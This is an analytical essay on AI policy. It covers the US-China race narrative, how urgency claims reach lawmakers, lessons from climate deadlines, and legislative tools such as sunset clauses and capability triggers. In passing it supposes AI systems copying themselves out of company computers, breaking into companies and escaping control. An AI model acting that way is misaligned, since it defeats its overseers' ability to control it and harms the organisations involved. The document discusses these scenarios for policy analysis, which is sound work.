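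Rendall and his two co-authors, who also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, reply directly to the argument about a healthy lead. They don't see how it was meant to work, because China would have to refrain from attacking while America built superintelligence, and then either accept American terms or be overthrown with bearable losses. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. They add that a lead makes the world safer only if the leader is willing to use it up, and they find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

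That last objection looks stronger since Trump promised in the autumn of 2026 never to "stifle" AI. But it is an objection to trusting Trump with a lead over China, and it doesn't show that a short lead would be safer than a long one. A more cautious president elected in 2028 would have more room to slow down if China were seven months behind than if it were two weeks behind.

Rendall and colleagues are more hesitant about the danger of war than the title of their paper suggests. They think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over a data center. They worry more about what would happen once an intelligence explosion was plainly under way. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and might already be something the two countries would fight over.

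### How the race narrative grew in Washington

American politicians worried about a race with China well before many of them had heard that AGI might be near. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, traces this history in an investigation that draws on "When the Chips Are Down", an academic paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues. The history starts in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

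Companies soon used the warnings for other purposes. Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused Facebook users' data. He said that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese companies. Defence contractors used the same argument to sell AI to the armed forces. Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022, and its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, has told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as America. The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The contractors' argument may not explain much of that rise, because generals could see for themselves that the technology was improving.

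Short timelines became important in US policy under President Biden. In October 2022 his administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. A commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had recommended the restrictions on the machines the year before. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, a belief spread among officials that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first. This made chips look like America's only remaining way to stop China in time.

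Trump kept describing AI as a race but changed the policy. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and Sacks said R1 proved Trump right. Trump's officials disagreed about chip exports in the same way as the companies. Anthropic, which thinks powerful AI is close, wants tight export controls, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling them. By October 2025, Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* was describing national security experts' anger at the government's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China again. The administration later allowed sales of the better H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that America hasn't consistently been racing. A government that expected the first superintelligence to rule the world would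 probably not sell its rival the chips.

AI companies and investors have used the race with China most directly to argue against laws at home. In 2024 California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China an opening. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the government on the Action Plan, including as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

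These campaigns support federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law. In the Action Plan, the administration instead threatens to limit AI-related federal funding for states whose laws it considers too burdensome, TIME reported. Either method would matter a great deal because Congress has passed no limits of its own on AI development. A federal law that overrode New York's RAISE Act without replacing it would leave the largest developers with fewer duties than they have now.

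The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, finds the same argument in disputes over competition and privacy law, which have little to do with when AGI arrives. A company might point to a race when opposing a rule against selling people's medical data, but a short timeline doesn't justify its opposition, because the rule would be as good or bad an idea in 2045 as in 2027.

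Some of the people who make these arguments profit from them. Lawfare noted that when "Situational Awareness" came out, Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on its thesis. Transformer reports that the fund now manages more than $1.5 billion. But anyone who sincerely believed his forecast would also want to invest in chips and power stations, so we can't infer much from the fund about whether he is right. Transformer discloses that its own main funder also paid for work at two of the research organisations that shaped Biden's strategy.

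Wang shows that someone can both believe in the race and fear it. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, he bought a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Later that year he, Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks wrote that several powers gambling on superintelligence at once would be playing "global Russian roulette". By November 2026 he was at Meta and urging the whole industry to change course.

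### What the senators heard

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied how such arguments reach lawmakers, using a Senate subcommittee's six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. The hearings had 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She grouped the statements by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses repeated and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies building it serve the nation's values.

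Some laws look impossible to people who believe nobody can stop AI. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker had used the same metaphor at an earlier hearing. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush.

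Appealing to national values makes other laws look foreign. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects faked videos, described China's approach as led by the state, Europe's as based on rights and America's as led by the market, and warned the senators against adopting China's rules. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself. A senator who agreed with both might see compulsory testing of all powerful models as un-American before anyone had discussed whether it would work.

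Leach writes openly as a critic, and she chose her examples to illustrate each theme, so readers can't tell how often witnesses said the opposite. She describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but she lists only eight of the 21 solely under that category and another five either partly under it or as former employees. Several of those five, such as Yoshua Bengio, are well known for wanting stricter rules.

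The hearings are also no proof that the testimony changed what senators did. In 2025 Blumenthal, who had thought a pause was impossible, joined Josh Hawley in proposing compulsory tests for loss of control. Even if he still believed AI was inevitable, he was willing to regulate it.

### Is China racing?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that China isn't racing, or at least not towards the goal that Washington imagines. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of these actors believe the story and others may be exaggerating on purpose.

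China's public plans support his view. Its AI+ Initiative, the most complete statement of its national strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one place, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state project. Chinese investment is also much smaller. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

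China is competing, however. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported in May 2025 that America led in the most cited AI research, but that China published more papers and filed over 70 per cent of the world's AI patents. Huawei was selling a chip comparable to the best American ones, which appealed to countries that American export rules shut out. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

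This evidence fits a contest over sales and influence, like the one Sacks describes, better than a sprint to superintelligence. Patents are a particularly weak sign of a sprint, because a company can patent a way to schedule cranes in a port without coming any closer to AGI. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence also has a gap, because a secret programme wouldn't appear in a five-year plan. And the Chinese government's calm in 2026 doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's prediction that it would wake up to AGI.

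If China does join the race, American policy may be part of the reason. The Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American controls corner China and push it to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. She recalls a Chinese participant saying that its opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. One conference remark is weak evidence, but it describes the mechanism that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument depends on.

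*Beyond the AI Race*, by Xiao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case. It argues that once speed is the priority, companies and governments share less about what has gone wrong, and each side reads the other's precautions as hostile. Xiao's most specific worry is that a faulty AI system could look like an attack, with too little time for anyone to check. Xiao doubts that the United States and China trust each other enough for a grand treaty, but suggests that they could compare testing methods, agree on definitions and set up a way to talk during AI incidents. Trump and Xi agreed on such a channel in September 2026 without either country having to stop competing.

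### What the public can want at once

In a survey of Americans published in 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about an AI arms race. Some participants read no message, and the others read a case for staying ahead of China, a warning about the dangers of an arms race, or an appeal to common humanity. Only the warning had a clear effect, and it made people more supportive of cooperation. On the whole, people mildly agreed both that America should invest more in military AI to keep up with China and that it should work with China to avoid an arms race. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to how many people hold each view now.

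When a poll asks about each goal separately, people can say both that America should lead in AI and that AI is moving too fast, because neither answer requires them to give anything up. In the October 2026 poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. If 70 per cent of the same people had also said that staying ahead of China was important, at least 34 per cent would have held both views, because the two groups add up to 134 per cent of the sample. A lobbyist for faster development could then accurately cite the majority who wanted to stay ahead of China, and a campaigner for a pause could accurately cite the majority who thought AI was moving too fast.

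Polls that make people choose between caution and staying ahead of China can produce a majority for either side, depending on the wording. "Should America slow down even if China takes the lead?" mentions a downside of caution and no benefit. "Should companies release models that haven't passed safety tests in order to beat China?" mentions a downside of speed instead. Both questions also assume that caution would lose America its lead, but that depends on how long the delay is and how large the lead is. A six-week delay for testing would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead, so a voter can consistently want America to be both careful and ahead. A more useful poll would tell people how long the lead is thought to be and ask how many months of it they would give up for caution.

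## Do deadlines help or harm deliberation?

Critics of the urgency claim fear that a public deadline stops people from weighing trade-offs, such as whether to give up six weeks of America's lead over China for better safety tests. They say a parliament that believes it has a year left will adopt the most readily available remedy or leave the choice to whoever can act fastest. The usual reply is that a parliament that waits has also made a choice. Both sides have a point, though the best evidence comes from climate policy and older emergencies rather than from AI.

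### How an issue becomes an emergency

Political scientists call this process securitization. A speaker with some authority says that a threat could destroy something the audience values, such as their country, and that ordinary procedure is too slow to save it. The speaker then asks for exceptional measures, such as secret decisions or powers that no court can review. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) stresses that the attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts both the threat and the measures.

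According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a speaker's success in convincing people of a threat shows only that the speaker was persuasive, not that the threat is real. It doesn't show that the threat is imaginary either, since an astronomer who had found an asteroid on course for Earth would go through the same steps to convince people.

Geoffrey Hinton's warning that Congress had "maybe a year" supplies a speaker, a threat and a shortage of time. Its audience has only half accepted it, since legislators have repeated the warning without passing any restriction. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would be a drastic law made in an ordinary way, because both chambers would have to pass it and courts could review it. A president imposing the same ban by emergency decree would be much closer to what the theory describes.

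Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells searched for this pattern in 25 American texts on AI from government bodies, technical experts and the press. They labelled passages by subject, counted the labels and distinguished three kinds of language. Writers using threat language name an enemy and demand urgent, exceptional action. Those using risk language describe conditions that could lead to harm and ask for precautions. Those using the language of ordinary politics treat AI as one more thing to regulate, with benefits that people can trade off against other goods.

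The American government has used both threat and risk language. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, mentions China 696 times. Military matters account for 10.67 per cent of its labels and regulation for 3.34 per cent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, military matters account for 1.60 per cent and regulation for 20.32 per cent. So officials can treat AI as a serious danger without calling for emergency powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think they should, because risk management is easier to sustain and to share with other countries.

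These counts show only how officials wrote, so they can't tell us what anyone did after reading them. Some of the labels are also debatable. The study classifies the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction as threat language that goes beyond ordinary risk management. But the statement compares AI with pandemics as well as nuclear war, and governments prepare for pandemics mostly through health agencies and annual budgets.

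Who is thought to be in danger also matters. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish between speakers who want to protect a country and those who want to protect humanity. The two aims can support each other. A government that fears a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen may make developers limit what their models can do in biology, which protects foreigners too. The aims conflict when the enemy is another state, because each side's caution then seems to help the other. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended speeding up work on AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The race narrative has so far influenced US policy more than the fear of extinction has, since the government has restricted chip exports to China but not AI development at home.

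*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China. It describes a paradox in which governments talk about safety, risk and accountability in similar terms but have fundamentally different rules.

*High vs. Low AGI* suggests that an abstract threat is easier to turn into a security issue because people have no experience that contradicts it. The American focus groups of 2026 suggest the opposite, since the story of the attack on Hugging Face seemed to persuade people who had been unmoved by a general warning.

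### Three charges against urgency

The mildest criticism of deadlines is that urgency narrows the options people consider. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international "off switch" for superintelligence. The investor Marc Andreessen wants technology and markets freed from regulation. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies how AI harms marginalised groups, wants research led by the communities it affects. Oldenburg and Papyshev find the same "critical juncture logic" in all three, in which the future depends on one radical change of course and other policies hardly matter.

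Oldenburg and Papyshev show that three manifestos each push one remedy, as manifestos are meant to do, but not that a deadline causes this. By their own account, MIRI warns of a narrow window, while DAIR objects to inequalities that have lasted for generations. If DAIR is as single-minded as MIRI without a deadline, something other than the deadline is probably responsible. The two researchers also see this rigid thinking in the fixed risk categories of the EU's AI Act, but they acknowledge that they don't explain how such ideas reach policymakers, and European lawmakers spent more than three years on the law.

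The autumn of 2026 provides a rough test of whether deadlines narrow the options people consider. While prominent people were saying that about a year remained, politicians and companies proposed more remedies than before the warnings, ranging from outside evaluators to an outright ban. The options could still narrow later, when a committee has time for only one bill. Researchers could check by comparing how many alternatives committees examine for urgent bills and for similar bills without a deadline.

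A more serious charge is that urgency leaves decisions to a few people. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat with emergency powers that strengthen the people already in charge. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened police and surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The nuclear threat led the United States to give the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and brought new levels of military secrecy. Cremer and Kemp argue that the threat of human extinction could be used to excuse almost anything. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has discussed fitting everyone with cameras and microphones to stop individuals from using a technology that could destroy civilisation.

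In these examples, presidents, generals and intelligence officials gain power. AI experts might lose influence along with everyone else. Cremer and Kemp are open to drastic measures. They complain that scholars of human extinction rarely consider banning dangerous technologies, and they want such choices made democratically.

Cremer and Kemp's historical cases fit some decisions about AI better than others. One person can order a nuclear launch partly because enemy missiles might arrive within half an hour. That reason doesn't apply to a legislature that has a year to regulate AI training. The comparison is closer when an AI system is copying itself out of a company's computers and somebody might have to cut the power within minutes. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where the executive had more emergency powers, even after allowing for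 the severity of the disaster. The powers may do harm, or countries with weak institutions may both grant more of them and run worse rescues.

In "AI 2027", a small committee ends up making the decisive choice because nobody made rules earlier. Someone who fears government by a small committee in 2027 therefore has a reason to want legislation in 2026.

The third charge is that talk of an approaching AGI makes one future seem inevitable. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AI companies present AGI as near enough that investors must hurry and regulators must keep out of the way, yet distant enough that nobody can hold the companies to their promises. The paper calls promises "deep hype" when they stretch so far into an undefined future that nobody can check them now.

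Belsunces Gonçalves describes the paper as theoretical and draws on selected statements by AI leaders. Several of those statements differ because the people who made them disagree, rather than because one company contradicted itself. In 2011, Shane Legg of DeepMind gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, while his colleague Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that it would begin to happen in 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves says shifting dates often follow funding cycles, but doesn't compare the dates of forecasts with those of funding rounds, which would be easy to do. The paper also misdates the pause letter of March 2023, placing it six days after a Senate hearing that took place in May.

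A public deadline is in one way the opposite of deep hype, because people can check it. In January 2028, anyone can see whether the superintelligence described in "AI 2027" has arrived. The charge of deep hype fits phrases such as "within our lifetimes" or "a few thousand days" much better.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report similar faults in peer-reviewed writing on existential risk. In the 81 papers they reviewed, they found many bold claims with little support. They also observe that doomsday scenarios imply a "closing window of action", which attracts attention whether or not the scenario is plausible. They searched in September 2024 and left out blogs and reports, so their sample doesn't include "AI 2027" or METR's measurements, which recent urgency claims mostly rely on. Their account of the politics is also loose. They credit Andreessen with helping to bring the existential-risk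 agenda into American policymaking, although his firm paid for a campaign against California's AI safety bill.

### Twelve years to save the climate

Climate campaigners have been setting deadlines for much longer than AI campaigners, and their best-known deadline started as a range. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, reported that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate, which was 12 to 34 years away. News outlets reported that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe.

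Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues trace how the climate deadline arose in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019). Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, and later expressed the danger as a temperature limit. Scientists then found that warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so they could convert the limit into a carbon budget, the amount people can still emit. Dividing the budget by annual emissions gives the number of years left, and so a date. A budget of 400 billion tonnes would last ten years if people emitted 40 billion a year, and twenty if they halved emissions at once.

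At each step the message became easier to understand and lost some of its uncertainty. Asayama (2021), in *Threshold, budget and deadline*, points out that the IPCC deliberately blurred the colours in its best-known chart of climate risks to show that no sharp line separates safe from dangerous warming. Some readers saw sharp lines anyway. Similarly, the title "AI 2027" made the most likely year sound like the only one.

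The climate deadline did prompt people to act. School strikes spread around the world, American politicians proposed a Green New Deal, and Britain's parliament declared a climate emergency. In *The climate emergency*, Hayes (2021) opposes making policy this way but partly credits emergency language for much of the political action on climate, "or at least talk". Even Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who co-wrote the 2019 warning about deadlines, told Grist that the 1.5°C goal may have mobilised people at first.

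Asayama and colleagues worry that officials who can't meet a deadline may look for a way to extend it. One way is to let warming pass 1.5°C for a few decades and judge success only by the final temperature. Another is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which would cool the planet without removing any carbon dioxide. People would then have to keep spraying or remove the carbon dioxide later. The AI equivalent of the first would be to redefine a danger threshold just as a company reaches it.

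They also expect officials to focus on meeting the number and neglect fairness. They fear that others will use the language of emergency for purposes the campaigners never intended, including authoritarian government. Asayama adds that a shortage of time can produce a "scarcity of politics", in which people argue about how to stay within the limit rather than how they want to live.

British experience gives these fears mixed support. Parliament's declaration of a climate emergency on 1 May 2019 created no emergency powers, and no authoritarian turn followed. The next month, the government committed the country to net zero emissions by 2050 through an ordinary order under a 2008 climate law. But the House of Commons debated one of the largest economic commitments in its history for only about 90 minutes, and approved it without a vote.

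### When the date passes

If the disaster people were warned about doesn't come, they may stop listening. Asayama and colleagues predict that climate deadlines will provoke such cry-wolf reactions and damage trust in climate science, but they don't test the prediction.

At least two climate deadlines had run out before the 12-year deadline helped start a worldwide youth movement in 2018. The British campaigner Andrew Simms warned in August 2008 that the world had 100 months before it reached a tipping point, and Prince Charles gave it 18 months the same year. As Hayes notes, the 100 months ended in 2016. The movement still grew, so the failure of Simms's deadline can't have done much harm to the 12-year one. This is weak evidence against a cry-wolf effect, because most of the school strikers were small children in 2008 and had probably never heard of Simms.

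It is also hard to say whether his warning failed. He gave a date for the end of the window, not for the disaster, so an uneventful January 2017 didn't refute him. The same goes for Hinton's year. If nothing terrible has happened by the end of 2027, Hinton could still say that Congress missed its chance and that the consequences are coming, though listeners may well lose patience with him.

Tornado warnings offer better data, because forecasters issue thousands of them and everyone can see which were wrong. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that American tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Trust in a warning can therefore matter a great deal, at least when people hear warnings often and have minutes to reach shelter. A senator who hears one warning about AI in 2026 and another in 2029 has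 far less evidence for deciding whether to trust them.

Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this worry about AI in June 2023, days after the statement on extinction came out. He thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. If so, the alarm of 2023 might look silly by 2028, and people worried about AI safety would have lost their credibility just as the danger became acute. With a year to go, that looks less likely, because models have broken into real companies and more politicians take the subject seriously than in 2023. The same thing could still happen with the shorter deadlines that people announced in 2026.

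Campaigners can lower this risk by giving no dates and arguing for rules that make sense on any timeline, such as a duty to report break-ins by AI models. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that much of what people propose for AI, such as making developers report their test results, is normal practice in aviation and pharmaceuticals and needs no talk of emergency. They think a system in which governments registered and controlled every powerful model would probably need such talk.

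An argument without a date gives a busy legislator no reason to choose an AI bill over the others on her desk. It also leaves out the timeline, which she needs to choose between slow measures and quick ones. Giving a probability is better than giving a deadline or no date at all. Someone who gives AGI a 25 per cent chance by 2030 hasn't raised a false alarm if 2030 passes without it, although headline writers may drop the percentage.

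### Where the comparison fails

Hulme objects to climate deadlines mainly because the climate has no cliff edge. He told Grist that climate change is unlike an asteroid, because the risk grows a little with every fraction of a degree and 1.6°C is still much better than 2°C. Some dangers from AI also grow gradually. If AI takes jobs over fifteen years, a retraining law passed in the sixth year would still help.

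Losing control of a superintelligent system would be more like the asteroid. If researchers at MIRI are right, a safety rule adopted a month after the system escapes would be useless. They may be wrong, but Hulme's objection can't settle the question because it assumes gradual harm. A deadline makes sense for loss of control in a way it doesn't for unemployment, and campaigners who give one date for "AI going well" fail to distinguish the two.

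Climate scientists can calculate a climate deadline from a physical relationship they have tested for years. Nobody has found a comparable law linking chips or research spending to AGI, and changing one poorly measured number can move the AI Futures Project's forecast by two and a half years. AI deadlines therefore need wider margins of error than climate deadlines, but people usually state them with narrower ones.

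A successful warning about AI would also be harder to recognise than one about the climate. When emissions fall, scientists can measure the fall and recalculate the date. If AI companies agreed to slow down and 2028 passed without a disaster, some people would say that the agreement had worked and others that there had never been any danger. Both views would be defensible, because nobody could observe what would have happened without the agreement.

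### What waiting costs

Deliberation takes time, and companies keep building AI while it goes on. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and some of its main duties won't apply until 2027 or 2028.

If an irreversible disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening in each year until a law prevents it, a law that takes one year has a 10 per cent chance of coming too late. For a law that takes three years, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Taking the two extra years therefore adds 17 percentage points of risk, which lawmakers must weigh against the errors they would make by hurrying.

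The hurried law can be less effective than the careful one and still prevent more disasters, because it is more likely to be in time. The careful law has a 73 per cent chance of being in time and the hurried law has a 90 per cent chance, so the hurried law prevents more disasters if it is more than about 81 per cent as effective as the careful one. The table shows how much this result depends on the size of the danger.

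| Chance of disaster each year | Three-year law comes too late | One-year law comes too late | Cost of the extra two years | Effectiveness the hurried law needs, compared with the careful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.9% | 2% | 3.9 points | 96% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 10% | 17.1 points | 81% |
| 30% | 65.7% | 30% | 35.7 points | 49% |

Suppose a careful law takes three years to pass and a hurried one takes one year. If the chance of disaster is 2 per cent a year, haste is worthwhile only if it hardly lowers the law's quality. At 30 per cent a year, haste is worthwhile even if the law is half as good. The choice of procedure therefore depends as much on the quality of the drafting as on the forecast. If a careful law would prevent the disaster 80 per cent of the time and a hurried one 50 per cent, the careful law is better at 10 per cent a year, with an overall success rate of 58 per cent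 against 45.

A careless definition could easily weaken a hurried law that much. Published descriptions of Sanders's bill, for example, differ on whether it covers AI that matches human abilities without exceeding them.

The calculation assumes that the danger lasts until a law ends it. If the danger would pass anyway after ten years, perhaps because researchers learned how to control such systems, the hurried law would need to be only 69 per cent as effective as the careful one, which would miss a larger share of the dangerous years. The calculation also leaves out the harm that a bad law does when no disaster was coming. If both laws are 80 per cent effective, hurrying prevents a further 13.7 per cent of the expected disasters. That is an enormous benefit if the disaster is human extinction, but if it is a wave of layoffs whose harm a government could partly repair afterwards, a law that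 also kept useful medical software off the market might do more harm than it prevented.

A slow legislative process sometimes improves a law by accident. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. When ChatGPT came out 19 months later, Parliament and the member states still had time to add some. If the EU had finished the law within a year, it would probably have had to start again in 2023.

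Legislators could also pass the hurried law in the first year and replace it with the careful one in the third. On the figures above, that prevents the disaster 67 per cent of the time, which is better than either law alone, but the first law would be hard to repeal.

### Ways to be both quick and careful

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The Patriot Act had a sunset clause covering 16 of its surveillance provisions, which were to expire in December 2005. In 2006, Congress made 14 of them permanent. The government relied on one of the other two as its legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, a practice Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. When that provision came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection, and in 2020 it let the provision lapse.

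The sunset clause mattered once the public had learned something new and lawmakers had to vote. Without a scandal, they mostly renewed the existing law. For AI, this suggests pairing an expiry date with a duty to publish evidence on how the law has worked. But if a pause on AI training had a sunset clause and expired during a political deadlock, companies could resume training without anyone having decided that they should.

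Governments can save time by drafting a law before they need it. After a 2016 exercise that simulated a flu pandemic, British officials prepared a draft bill. When Covid-19 arrived, ministers used the draft for the Coronavirus Act, which was well over 300 pages long and went through Parliament in six days in March 2020. By mid-May, prosecutors had reviewed 44 charges under the act and found all of them wrong, mostly because police had applied a power over potentially infectious people to people who showed no sign of infection.

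The draft saved ministers months, but it couldn't give police officers time to learn the law. An AI bill drafted in advance would also need rehearsals, in which regulators and companies practised tasks such as shutting down a model that had escaped. The bill should be public too, because a secret draft may just reflect what an agency has long wanted, whereas most of the deliberation is already done on one that outsiders have criticised for two years.

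Lawmakers can also tie rules to a measured ability instead of a date. They agree in advance what must happen if a model shows that ability, so they can debate calmly now and act quickly later without having to settle when AGI will arrive. Anthropic's safety policy works this way. In May 2025, the company couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would give serious help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon. It applied the stricter safeguards on the day of release, without waiting to prove that the model had the ability that would require them.

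That is a good result for a trigger that acts on suspicion. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has worked less well. In November 2026 the company gave two different answers about it. By then the dispute was about the measurement, and Anthropic was the one deciding whether its own AI had met the threshold.

President Biden's executive order used a simpler trigger, requiring developers to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone with the records can count operations, but Oldenburg and Papyshev object that the order equates computing power with danger, when a smaller model with better methods can be more dangerous than a larger one. Because the trigger rested on an executive order, President Trump could revoke it alone, and he did so in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

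Unlike these devices, citizens' assemblies bring more people into the decision. Organisers choose ordinary citizens more or less at random, let them hear experts and opponents, and ask them for recommendations. Cremer and Kemp recommend such assemblies, partly because they expect a varied group to make fewer mistakes than a small elite, and partly because voters are unlikely to accept a gamble with their own lives.

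Ireland used a citizens' assembly to consider abortion, an issue its politicians had avoided for years. Ninety-nine citizens and a judge met over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017, and most voted for a far more liberal law than politicians had expected. In May 2018, 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. France's climate assembly fared worse. President Macron promised in 2019 to pass on its proposals "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of the 149. In 2021, the assembly's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10.

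The citizens worked quickly in both countries, and politicians decided whether their work had any effect. If an assembly on AI began in January 2027 and took as long as Ireland's, it would report that August, before Hinton's year was over. The Irish law came about 18 months after the assembly's report, mostly because the constitution required a referendum. With the same delay, a law on AI would come in early 2029.
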